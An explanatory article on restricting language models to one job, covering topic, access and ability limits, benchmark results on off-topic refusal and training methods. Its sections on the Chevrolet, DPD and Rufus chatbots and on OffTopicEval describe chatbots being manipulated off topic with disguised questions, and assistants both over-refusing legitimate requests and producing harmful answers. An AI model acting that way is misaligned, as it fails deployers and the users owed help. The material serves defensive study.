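# Language models restricted to one job: coding assistants, tutors and document-based assistants, and how safe they are

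## What does it mean to restrict a language model to one job?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Companies then use these models for much narrower jobs, such as tracking a parcel, fixing a programmer's code, teaching fractions or answering staff questions from the company handbook. Each of these is a *narrow deployment*, a language model offered for one job or subject, whatever else the underlying model can do.

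The underlying model can usually do much more than its one job because of how developers train it. In a post on the forum LessWrong about keeping models to their application, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues explain that the early general models only extended text, so a user who typed in a question often got back a list of similar questions. Developers then added *instruction tuning*, further training on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, after which the models gave answers. Neither step is specific to one job. The training text mixes chemistry, law, recipes and computer code, and the finished model can handle all of them to some degree.

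Training a large model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one, so most companies adapt. The organisation that trains the model is the *developer*, and the one that offers it to users for a job is the *deployer*. Burger King, for instance, is testing a voice assistant called Patty in about 500 restaurants, where staff ask it about stock and sales through their headsets. Patty runs on a customised model from OpenAI. In the Fast Company article *Meet ‘Patty,’ Burger King’s new AI assistant that lives in employees’ headsets*, the chain's chief digital officer says that another developer's model could replace OpenAI's. Shoppers in Amazon's app see a single assistant, Rufus, but Amazon says that software passes each question to one of several models, including Claude Sonnet from the developer Anthropic, Amazon's own Nova, and a custom model that draws on Amazon's store data.

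### What a deployer can adjust

The quickest adjustment is the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages and that the user normally doesn't see. A fast-food chain might tell the assistant to discuss only the menu. Writing one takes minutes, but it is the weakest of the methods here because, as Delcourt and colleagues put it, system prompts "do not change the model at all". The model receives the deployer's instructions and the user's message as one text, and either part can influence its output. Nik Kale, a security specialist who spoke to CIO magazine for *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), called a system prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Developers have trained models to give the deployer's instructions priority when the two conflict, which helps, but the outcome still depends on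 how the model interprets them.

*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, say ten thousand good tutoring conversations, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A *filter* leaves the model unchanged and checks the text going in or coming out. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second language model that sorts requests into allowed and disallowed.

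*Tools* let a model do more than write. The model produces a request in a fixed format, such as "look up order 4417", and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. Tools can also send an email, run a program or delete a file. Deployers can also connect a model to documents through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection and gives them to the model to answer from.

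### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a school builds a mathematics tutor for its twelve-year-olds on a general model. The school could mean three quite different things by "restricting" that model.

The developer of a tutor could set a *topic limit*, a rule or mechanism that determines which requests the assistant answers. A system prompt might tell the tutor to help only with school mathematics, and a filter might block off-topic requests that the tutor would otherwise answer. A question about fractions is then *in scope*, and a request for a history essay is *out of scope*. If the limit works, the tutor refuses to write the essay, even though the underlying model is able to.

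An *ability limit* is a change to the model itself, so that it cannot do certain things even when asked. For example, the developer might try to remove the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. If that succeeded, a pupil who got around the topic limit still couldn't get that knowledge from the model.

An *access limit* restricts the tools and data the assistant can use and the permissions it has. The tutor might have access to a calculator and the pupil's own exercises, but not to a web browser, email or anyone else's marks.

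A deployer can restrict an assistant's topics, its knowledge or its tools without restricting the others, and people who discuss "restricted" assistants often have only one of these in mind. A tutor instructed to discuss only mathematics still has the knowledge of chemistry it gained in training. If its developer removes that knowledge but doesn't limit its topics, it will still write a history essay. A tutor whose only restriction is having no tools can't change a grade, but it will talk about anything. An assistant that stays on topic but has too much access deserves the most attention. If a mathematics tutor can write to the gradebook, a pupil might persuade it to change the score on a fractions quiz without ever leaving the subject of mathematics. Similarly, a coding assistant that discusses only code may have permission to delete files, and a topic filter wouldn't stop it because deleting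 files is an ordinary part of programming.

Rufus has changed in this way. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant* criticized an early version because it could not add an item to the cart or reorder an old purchase. Amazon now says Rufus fills the cart by itself and, for Prime subscribers who ask, watches a price for up to six months and then buys the item with the customer's default payment method, leaving 24 hours to cancel. The topic is still shopping, but a mistake can now cost the customer money instead of just producing a bad recommendation.

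One solid advantage of access limits is that ordinary software enforces them. If a tutoring assistant has no connection to the database of marks, nobody can get marks out of it, however they phrase the request. Johnny Halife, technology chief of the software firm Southworks, began his advice to IT Brew (2026) with this kind of limit, saying that the AI should be able to reach only the databases it absolutely needs.

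### Models built for one job

A deployer can also use a model that never had wider abilities, instead of giving a general model a narrow role. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO that companies should drop large models for customer service and use small ones that cover a single segment, such as the ingredients in a food company's products. A company can run such a model on its own machines and lock it down. Leggett also called this the most expensive option.

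Many older chatbots are narrower still, because they only pick from answers that a person wrote in advance. Users often cannot tell whether an answer comes from a script or a language model, and some products combine the two. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, startled shoppers by talking about its "mother". According to The Conversation, the company's comments pointed to a years-old script, although the remarks looked like the output of an uncontrolled language model. The script probably appeared when a customer typed something resembling a birthdate.

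### Early public failures

The first famous case involved a sales chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. Fullpath, a software firm, supplied the chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. Chris White, a software engineer, noticed the ChatGPT label while looking at cars and asked the chatbot for a program in Python, a programming language, which it wrote. After his screenshots spread, other people tested the chatbot too. One of them gave it instructions that got it to "sell" him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and declare the offer binding. The offer was not binding, and Fullpath took the chatbot off that site. Upworthy reports that the chat has since returned, apparently without the ability to negotiate.

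Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reviews some of the chatbot's logs, which most retellings leave out. In those logs, the chatbot often refused silly requests and kept steering the conversation back to cars. Fullpath's chief executive said that people had kept trying for hours and that the chatbot revealed no confidential dealership data. So the topic limit sometimes failed when people pushed hard, and the screenshots that went viral showed those failures.

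In January 2024, a customer named Ashley Beauchamp could get no useful help from the chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery firm, and started asking it for other things. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the chatbot swore, wrote a haiku criticising the company and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. This was a plainer failure than the one-dollar car, because asking for a poem takes very little skill.

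There are more reports about Rufus, and they are harder to judge because the boundary of "shopping" is vague. In March 2026, after a user posted an answer about robot sensors, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* described getting Rufus to compare two families of computer processor on the first try, then having little success with anything else. A reader objected in the comments that comparing processors is what a shopping assistant is for. That's a fair point, and Amazon itself gives the weather in Rome in April as a question that Rufus can handle. CIO had a clearer result when it reproduced a case in which Amazon's customer service bot wrote code for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard programming exercise unrelated to shopping. The most worrying report concerns researchers who, according to Fast Company, saw Rufus refuse to help find a basic item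 of clothing and then list places to obtain dangerous chemicals. The first response was an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request it should have answered, and the second was an answer it should have withheld.

### The McDonald's and Chipotle stories

In the spring of 2026, two more stories of this kind spread internationally, though the evidence for both is weak. In one, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's support chatbot would debug Python code. The Croatian news site 24sata repeated the claim as fact in *McDonald's uveo AI chatbot za narudžbe, ljudi ga koriste za kodiranje*. Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. This denial is limited evidence, because it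 came from an anonymous source on the company's behalf.

The evidence is less clear for Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. A LinkedIn post in March appeared to show Pepper answering a coding question. Chipotle's communications manager told CIO by email that the image was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot code. She did not answer when the magazine asked what Pepper does use and how the company knew the image was fake. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treats the episode as a real fault that has since been fixed. It identifies the man who posted the image as the head of Docket, and also lists Docket among the products that companies can buy to test their chatbots. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, published in June, describes developers who connected Pepper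 to a coding program and says that Chipotle then changed its system to stop them. The Gizmodo article does not mention Chipotle's denial or any test by its own reporter.

According to Chipotle's statement, Pepper is built for one job and could not have written the code at all. Gizmodo's account contradicts this, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. The other cases are better supported because a reporter read the Chevrolet logs, DPD admitted the fault, and CIO itself got Amazon's bot to produce code. A screenshot on its own is poor evidence, and even a genuine one doesn't show how often a limit fails. That takes measurement, and researchers have done some on ordinary websites. *Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, examined 20 customer service chatbot plug-ins and identified thousands of sites using plug-ins with serious vulnerabilities.

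### Why deployers bother

Trade magazines emphasise cost as the reason to restrict a model. Many deployers pay by the *token*, a word or a piece of one. Kale estimated for CIO that a question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a program more than 2,000, roughly ten times as many. Another analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, said that off-purpose or complex queries making up 5 to 8 per cent of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the bill. This is plausible, since if 5 per cent of sessions cost ten times the normal amount, they take 0.5 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 34 per cent of spending, though the 5 per cent is an assumption. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubted that the cost matters much to large organisations, most of which pay a flat rate or run their own models. A third analyst wondered why anyone would bother using a company's assistant for other tasks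 when ChatGPT has a free version.

Damage to a company's reputation is easier to see than wrong answers, but accuracy matters more to the customer. One post about DPD's chatbot drew 800,000 views in a day. After testers found Olive quoting wrong prices for basic groceries, The Conversation explained that a language model does not have today's prices unless the deployer connects it to a live database. The assistant can also give plausible but false answers on any other subject the deployer has not prepared for. Wrong answers also expose the deployer to legal liability, since a Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger.

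Another concern is misuse, or what a stranger could get out of the model or make it do. Delcourt and colleagues borrow an argument from computer security. Nobody agrees on a complete list of things an assistant should refuse, so a deployer who forbids them one at a time will always be behind. The deployer would do better to allow only what serves its own purpose and block everything else by default, as a well-run network blocks unknown visitors.

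An assistant has to judge what a sentence is about, which is harder than checking a password on a network. If its restrictions are too tight, the product stops being useful. Part of Marketplace Pulse's complaint about the early Rufus was that it was too careful and restricted to be much help in recommending products. The school's tutor would soon have the same problem. A standard algebra exercise asks how many litres of a 20 per cent acid solution to mix with a 50 per cent one, and a filter that blocks chemistry may well block this question too.

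## Which abilities does a narrow job not need?

A filter that blocks the acid problem takes away something the mathematics tutor needs, so a deployer has to work out what the job requires before choosing limits. An old rule in computer security, *least privilege*, is to give each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) applies this rule to AI. It says a model in use should typically get its input and the hardware to run on, and no access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. If someone hacks the model, the damage is then limited to what its permissions allow.

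Taken literally, this would ruin some products. A coding assistant that can't open files isn't much use, so the deployer has to add back the abilities each job needs.

### An inventory for three assistants

A coding assistant has to read programming languages, follow instructions in ordinary English and reason about what a program will do when it runs. It needs to see the project's files, and usually needs permission to change them and run tests. It also needs broad general knowledge, because programs deal with many subjects. A programmer writing payroll software, for example, will ask about tax brackets.

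The school's tutor needs to know school mathematics and be able to explain it to a twelve-year-old. It also has to work out why a pupil made a mistake. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and added the denominators, and repeating the correct answer won't help much. Word problems also require some everyday knowledge of things like trains, recipes and acid solutions.

An assistant that answers staff questions from a company handbook needs the least knowledge of its subject, because retrieval supplies the facts. It still needs enough skill with language to connect the question "Can I carry over my holiday?" with a passage headed "Accrual of annual leave", combine passages where necessary, and recognise when the handbook has no answer.

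The table lists abilities these assistants could do without. The entries are judgements based on what each job involves, not experimental results. "Cheapest" means the least costly limit that would hold well enough, given how bad the harm is.

| Assistant | Can do without | Harm this would prevent | Cheapest adequate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Weapons-related biology | Help with making a dangerous pathogen | Ability |
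| All three | Romantic role-play | Emotional dependence; sexual content reaching a child | Topic |
| All three | Payment authority | Purchases nobody wanted | Access |
| All three | Memory across users | One person's private details turning up in another's answers | Access |
| Coding assistant | Passwords for live systems | Deleted or stolen customer data | Access |
| Coding assistant | The open web, beyond a few documentation sites | Hostile instructions on web pages; company code leaking out | Access |
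| Tutor | The open web | Unsuitable pages; pupils' data leaving the school | Access |
| Tutor | Permission to change marks | Falsified grades | Access |
| Tutor | Writing essays for other subjects | Cheating on homework | Topic |
| Document assistant | Files that the person asking may not open | Leaked salaries or legal advice | Access |
| Document assistant | Sending email | Confidential passages leaving the company | Access |
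| Document assistant | Answering from general knowledge | Invented company policy | Topic |

Eight of the twelve rows call for an access limit. Most of these limits take almost no work because the deployer just doesn't connect the tool. Knowledge and conversational style are harder to withhold because there is nothing to disconnect. A topic limit is probably enough to keep a coding assistant out of romantic role-play, since a failure would mostly be embarrassing. The same failure would be much worse in a children's tutor, so a school might reasonably pay for a filter on top of the system prompt.

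Weapons-related biology is the only row marked for an ability limit. A topic limit that fails once in ten thousand attempts is fine for homework essays, but a single good answer about a pathogen could do unacceptable harm. Removing an ability means changing the model, which only someone with a copy of it can do. That is usually the developer, who could remove the ability once for every deployer, if removal works at all.

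The abilities an assistant doesn't need depend on its exact job. A French tutor needs role-play, because ordering in an imaginary café is a standard exercise. A document assistant at a vaccine company may have to discuss pathogens regularly.

### Abilities that are hard to separate

Suppose a website's login form pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of a command instead of a name may be able to get other people's records. To repair the form, a coding assistant has to work out that this attack is possible and how it would work, which an attacker also wants to know. The programmer may also ask it to check the repair with a test that performs a small version of the attack. If a developer managed to remove the assistant's knowledge of such attacks, it would go on writing insecure forms and couldn't spot the problem in them.

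The deployer can limit the assistant's reach by letting it run the test against a copy of the site on the programmer's own machine and blocking connections to other machines. A user can still copy the finished attack and run it elsewhere, so misuse of coding tools remains a problem even with good access limits.

A tutor for teenagers also needs to recognise distress, even though it doesn't need to hold a long conversation about it. A fourteen-year-old might write, in the middle of an exercise, that she can't do fractions and doesn't want to be alive. A filter that treats her message as off-topic would remind her to stick to mathematics. The school could instead use a separate model to detect such messages, show a reply that a person wrote in advance, and alert a named teacher.

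The handbook assistant needs some general knowledge of employment to understand a sentence about notice periods during probation, but that knowledge also lets it produce a plausible notice period when the handbook doesn't give one. The deployer can't remove the knowledge without making the assistant worse at reading the handbook, so the deployer has to restrict how the assistant uses it.

Restricting what a system does without limiting what it knows can work well. Drexler (2019) makes this point in *Reframing Superintelligence*, using machine translation as his example. A good translator has to understand sport, technical subjects and cultural references, and more knowledge makes it better. Its task is still tightly bounded, because it takes in text and returns the same text in another language.

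Translation is an unusually favourable example, though, because the input largely determines the output. A user can't get much out of a translator that wasn't already in the source text. Coding assistants and tutors, by contrast, write new material on request. Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like translation.

### The case for specialised systems

Drexler wrote his report in response to the common picture of advanced AI as one general agent pursuing goals in the world. He proposed that many services, each focused on its own task, could together provide the same range of abilities, so no single service would need every skill. Developers could test the services separately, reuse the reliable ones and set some to check the work of others. They could also monitor which services a system calls. For example, a system that organises food production has good reason to call a recipe service,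 but a call to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should raise an alarm.

He also argued that narrow training keeps a system's abilities narrow, because information absent from its inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. He expected skills far from the task, such as a translation system's ability to steer a vehicle, to be "reliably absent". This argument is sound for a system that developers train for one job, but it doesn't apply to most of today's narrow deployments, because their underlying models have trained on text about nearly everything.

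El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, and specialised if they can ask for only a few. They first address objections to specialised systems. They see no reason to extend to software the worry that narrow, repetitive work makes people bored and unhappy. A harder objection comes from *Stein's paradox*, a statistical result about estimating three or more quantities. It shows that a method that pools all the data can have a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity separately, which suggests that learning from everything should beat learning from one field. They reply that the result ignores how much computing is needed and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. An attacker who plants false examples in a pooled dataset can distort the results for everyone.

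One argument for narrow models rests mostly on security. The more *parameters* a model has (the adjustable numbers inside it), the harder it is to protect. The leading technique for keeping training data private adds a little noise to every parameter, so a large model needs a lot of noise. The leading defences against examples planted in the training data look for outliers, but in a very large model the genuine examples are so scattered that a planted one doesn't stand out. Varied data from the web makes this worse. Models that accept long inputs also give users more room for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to break its restrictions.

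The paper also argues from engineering that people can examine a narrow component thoroughly. For example, SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, does only one thing. Researchers have studied it for decades, and much software now relies on it. The paper's analogies to Adam Smith's pin factory and to company towns, where one firm was employer, shop and school at once, are much weaker evidence about software.

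The security argument applies only to a small model trained on selected data. A general model with a topic limit gains none of this protection, even though it would count as specialised under the paper's definition if users could get only mathematics from it.

### Danger within the job

Specialisation removes only the harms that fall outside the job. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes this point about biology and hacking. For an expert who wants to build a new bioweapon, a model only needs to be very good at biology. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. The article is commentary and its prediction could be wrong, but the point about specialisation is hard to dispute. Drexler accepts it too, and lists help for malicious users among the risks of AI services.

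El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that even a component with few permissions can do serious harm if other software acts on its output without checking it. They give the example of a model that drafts email replies. If a program sends the drafts automatically, an attacker can use the model to spread a worm, which is a message that makes each recipient's system forward it.

How much safer a model becomes when it is restricted to one job depends heavily on the job. Nearly all the seriously harmful output a mathematics tutor could produce lies outside mathematics, so a perfect topic limit would make it much safer. The same kind of limit would reduce the danger from a coding assistant far less, because its most dangerous outputs are programs.

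### What happened to BloombergGPT

Specialised models also have to be good enough for someone to want them. The best-known example in finance is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *BloombergGPT* that general models could not replace ones built for a particular field, and reported that their model beat existing models on financial tasks by wide margins.

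BloombergGPT soon lost that lead. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of two general models from OpenAI. On a test made up of series of linked questions about figures in company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43 per cent correctly, ChatGPT 60 per cent and GPT-4 76 per cent. Financial experts scored 89 per cent. On a test of judging whether sentences from financial news were positive or negative, BloombergGPT scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 scored 0.86.

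The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. Li and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models may have won because they were larger. BloombergGPT did beat GPT-4 on one task, identifying the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, by 60.8 points to 56.7, but GPT-NeoX, an older general model, scored 61.0.

Much narrower models did better. BERT, a small model fine-tuned only to classify headlines about commodities, scored 95 on that task, while GPT-4 scored 86. On the name-finding task, a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements scored 82.7, well above every language model. The same kind of model scored 17.2 when trained on general text instead. A system built for one fixed task could beat the best general model of 2023, but it could also fail badly when the text differed from its training data. This makes such a system a poor fit for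 tutoring, because pupils can type anything.

BloombergGPT was also expensive to train. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a more open approach to financial models, estimated the cost at about $2.67 million and noted that such a model goes out of date quickly as markets move.

BloombergGPT wasn't particularly narrow either. Wu and colleagues trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The general text included about 21 billion tokens of biomedical papers, more than four times as much as Bloomberg's own news and analysis. A deployer can't tell from the label "finance model" which other subjects a model has learned.

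### Small models for agents

The argument has since moved from whole fields to single steps of a job. An *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using tools. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that small models should do most of this work. A model is "small" in this sense if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

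"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" points out that companies write long prompts to restrict a large general model to a small part of its skills. A small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough, and would cost less. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Training the small model on a single output format should also reduce the mistakes that break the surrounding software.

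NVIDIA has a commercial interest in small models. The paper cites the company's own small models as evidence and its software as a way to run them, although the authors state that the views are theirs alone. NVIDIA also sells chips for running large models, so it has an interest in those too.

The evidence is suggestive. An 8-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using tools. In other examples, small models matched much larger ones from two years earlier, which doesn't help a deployer choosing between a small and a large model today. The paper argues that fine-tuning and simpler subtasks can close the gap between small and large models. It is more cautious about cost. A company that runs its own model has to pay for staff and idle machines, and the paper concedes that "the jury is still out" on whether large shared services will stay cheaper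 for that reason.

Their method for switching to small models can expose personal data. The company records the requests its agent makes, collects 10,000 to 100,000 examples, groups them by task and fine-tunes a small model on each group. They warn that the company must remove personal data before fine-tuning, because it could otherwise leak from one user's account to another's. A school that stops its tutor from carrying memories from one pupil to another could undo that limit by training the next tutor on pupils' conversations.

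*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of this work, also recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements that need nuanced understanding. A message from a distressed student during a fractions exercise is one of those cases. If a small model handles the lesson, the system still has to recognise the message and pass it on.

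## How well do models keep to the topic they are given?

A tutor may have to refuse to write a history essay, answer a question about acids and pass on a message from a distressed student, so it must tell these requests apart. An assistant can fail by answering requests outside its scope, as the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot did when it wrote Python, or by refusing requests it should answer. Researchers have to count both mistakes, because counting only the first would give a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything.

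### A test with 21 assistants

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in assistants that had only a system prompt to keep them on topic. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments, one for a bank and one for a personnel department. Each prompt describes the job, lists what the assistant may and must not do, warns about attempts to change its instructions and supplies a standard refusal, with examples. Many real deployers probably write less careful prompts.

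The team gave every assistant three sets of questions. The in-scope set had 50 questions per assistant. GPT-5 wrote them, and three people checked them, keeping only those that all three considered part of the job. The plain out-of-scope set had 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law. For the third set, the team used a language model to rewrite those factual questions for each assistant so that they looked like part of its job but kept the same answers. Including versions in Chinese and Hindi, each model received more than 220,000 questions.

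The score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions that a model accepts (A) and the share of out-of-scope questions that it refuses (R), or 2AR / (A + R). R is the average of the refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-scope questions.

Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, for example, accepted 99.62 per cent of in-scope questions. It refused 69.73 per cent of the plain out-of-scope questions and only 4.21 per cent of the disguised ones, so R is (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97. Its score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97), or 53.9. An ordinary average of A and R would give 68.3. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a model can't make up for failing to refuse out-of-scope questions by accepting every in-scope one. A model that answered or refused every question would score zero.

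| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain out-of-scope refused (%) | Disguised out-of-scope refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
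| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

These are English results for a selection of the models. Mistral, Qwen and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The twelve open-weight models in the paper's main comparison refused, on average, about 70 per cent of plain out-of-scope questions and 26 per cent of disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with the same prompts alone. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are for an older generation than deployers can now buy.

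A determined user can still get even the highest-scoring models to go off topic. Lei and colleagues further transformed a programming question that the system prompt ruled out, and both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 answered it. They describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a safe assistant.

The single score can also mislead a deployer because it gives disguised questions the same weight as plain ones. That makes sense for a company that expects people to attack its assistant, but most bank customers just want to know about their account. Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B, but it refused 27 per cent of the in-scope questions. Qwen refused only 1 per cent of them and still turned away nearly every plain out-of-scope question, so it would be the better choice for a bank with ordinary customers.

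Over-refusal may also be worse in practice than the table shows. The three checkers had to agree that a question was in scope, so borderline cases like the acid problem were probably left out. GPT-4o mini refused 35 per cent even of questions that were clearly part of its job.

The strangest result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused far more disguised questions than plain ones. It might treat a plain exam question as harmless and an odd mixture of banking and anatomy as suspicious, but the benchmark can't show whether that is the reason.

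Disguising a question to get a free answer from a bank's chatbot also makes the answer less likely to be correct. Llama-3.3 70B correctly answered 83.5 per cent of the original exam questions and 71.3 per cent of the versions disguised for the bank's assistant.

The ranking changes with the language. Qwen-3 235B rose from 77.8 in English to 88.2 in Hindi, mostly because it refused more disguised questions. Some of the other Chinese and Hindi scores may be unreliable because they don't match the paper's own formula. For example, the printed Chinese score for Google's Gemma-3 27B is 22.3, but applying the formula to its acceptance and refusal rates gives about 45.

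### Does reasoning make a model stray?

Lei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning before a reply makes models more likely to answer out-of-scope questions, perhaps because a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a disguised one. They base this on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which scored 58.1 on average without reasoning and 44.2 with it.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Of the seven model sizes tested with and without reasoning, five scored lower with it, some of them much lower. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6 to 34.2. The other two sizes improved, with the 30-billion-parameter model rising from 65.1 to 88.6 and the 4-billion-parameter model from 50.9 to 78.7. With reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter model refused 93 per cent of disguised questions, up from 24 per cent, while its acceptance of in-scope questions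 fell only from 84.6 to 82.1 per cent. Its score of 88.6 is well above those of the two open-weight models named as the strongest in the paper's summary.

The paper's list of models offers a likely explanation. The two sizes that improved had separate models for reasoning and for direct answers, while each of the other five used one model in both modes. The differences may therefore come from how Alibaba trained each model rather than from reasoning itself. A deployer choosing between two versions of a model would learn more from testing both than from a rule about reasoning.

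### Does an off-topic answer mean that control is lost?

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and they treat such answers as a sign that its other safeguards may not be working either.

The benchmark doesn't test whether assistants that stray off topic also comply with harmful requests. Its out-of-scope questions are ordinary exam questions, and a bank's assistant that simplifies a fraction for a customer breaks the bank's rule without doing anything dangerous. Developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests, whatever the system prompt says. The link could well exist, but to support the claim, researchers would have to test the same assistants on harmful requests as well.

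The paper has evidence that one off-topic answer leads to more. The researchers took a disguised question that a model had already answered, put it at the start of a conversation with the personnel assistant, and then asked other out-of-scope questions. Llama-3.3 70B's refusals fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent for plain questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 per cent for disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 74.2 to 23.3 per cent. So a test with single questions can make an assistant look more reliable than it would be in a long conversation.

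### Improving the prompt

A deployer whose model strays off topic will probably try rewriting the prompt first. Lei and colleagues split their prompts into eight parts and added them back one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18 per cent of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first part, 85 per cent with six parts and 71 per cent with all eight, so more instructions helped up to a point. Even with the best of these prompts, it refused only 5 per cent of disguised questions.

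The paper's claim that longer prompts have little effect on in-scope questions holds for Llama but not for Mistral 24B, whose acceptance of these questions fell from 91 to 72 per cent as its refusals of disguised questions rose from 7 to 77 per cent. Much of Mistral's high ranking in the table comes from a longer prompt that also made it refuse legitimate questions.

The team also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to return to the system prompt before answering. This raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0, and the model still accepted 98 per cent of in-scope questions. But the reminder halved Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions, from 74 to 37 per cent, and cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 97 to 57 per cent.

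Another added instruction is for the model to restate the user's question in its shortest form before answering, which removes much of the disguise. This raised GPT-5's score from 89.0 to 92.2 and Llama's from 53.9 to 77.3, but lowered Gemma's. Both instructions add a few words to each request, so they are worth trying, as long as the deployer also checks how many legitimate questions the assistant now refuses.

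### Training a model to refuse

Fine-tuning a model, rather than just instructing it, can make it worse at keeping to its topic. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 in-scope and out-of-scope examples for ten assistants, and both scored lower afterwards. Qwen-3 4B's score fell from 50.9 to 8.9 because, after training, it refused only 3 per cent of plain out-of-scope questions.

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2026), Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM had more success with training. They compared several ways of limiting a model to chosen tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each model had to learn one fixed set of tasks, which is probably easier than learning to follow any of ten prompts. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters and assumed access to two sets of example requests, one in scope and one out of scope, usually with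 2,048 requests each.

Their simplest method is a system prompt that lists the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." They also used this prompt with all the other methods.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give a particular reply to each example request, which is the correct answer if the request is in scope and the fixed refusal if it is not. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss for one example is usually −log p(y | q), where p(y | q) is the probability that the model gives the desired reply y to the request q. This loss is zero if the model is certain to give that reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. The total loss is L = G + λR, where G is the loss on in-scope requests, R is the loss on out-of-scope requests and λ sets the balance between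 them. Yunis and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives G and R equal weight.

*Preference training* shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same request. The better reply is the correct answer if the request is in scope and the refusal if it is out of scope. This study uses direct preference optimization, with the standard loss −log σ(β(a − b)), where a is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for the better reply and the original model's, and b is the same for the worse reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse reply to the better one, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original.

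A *probe* checks whether a request is in scope without changing the language model. As the model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called its *internal states*. Yunis and colleagues averaged these numbers within each layer, joined the averages together and trained a small separate network on them to label the request as in or out of scope. The language model answers only if the probe accepts the request.

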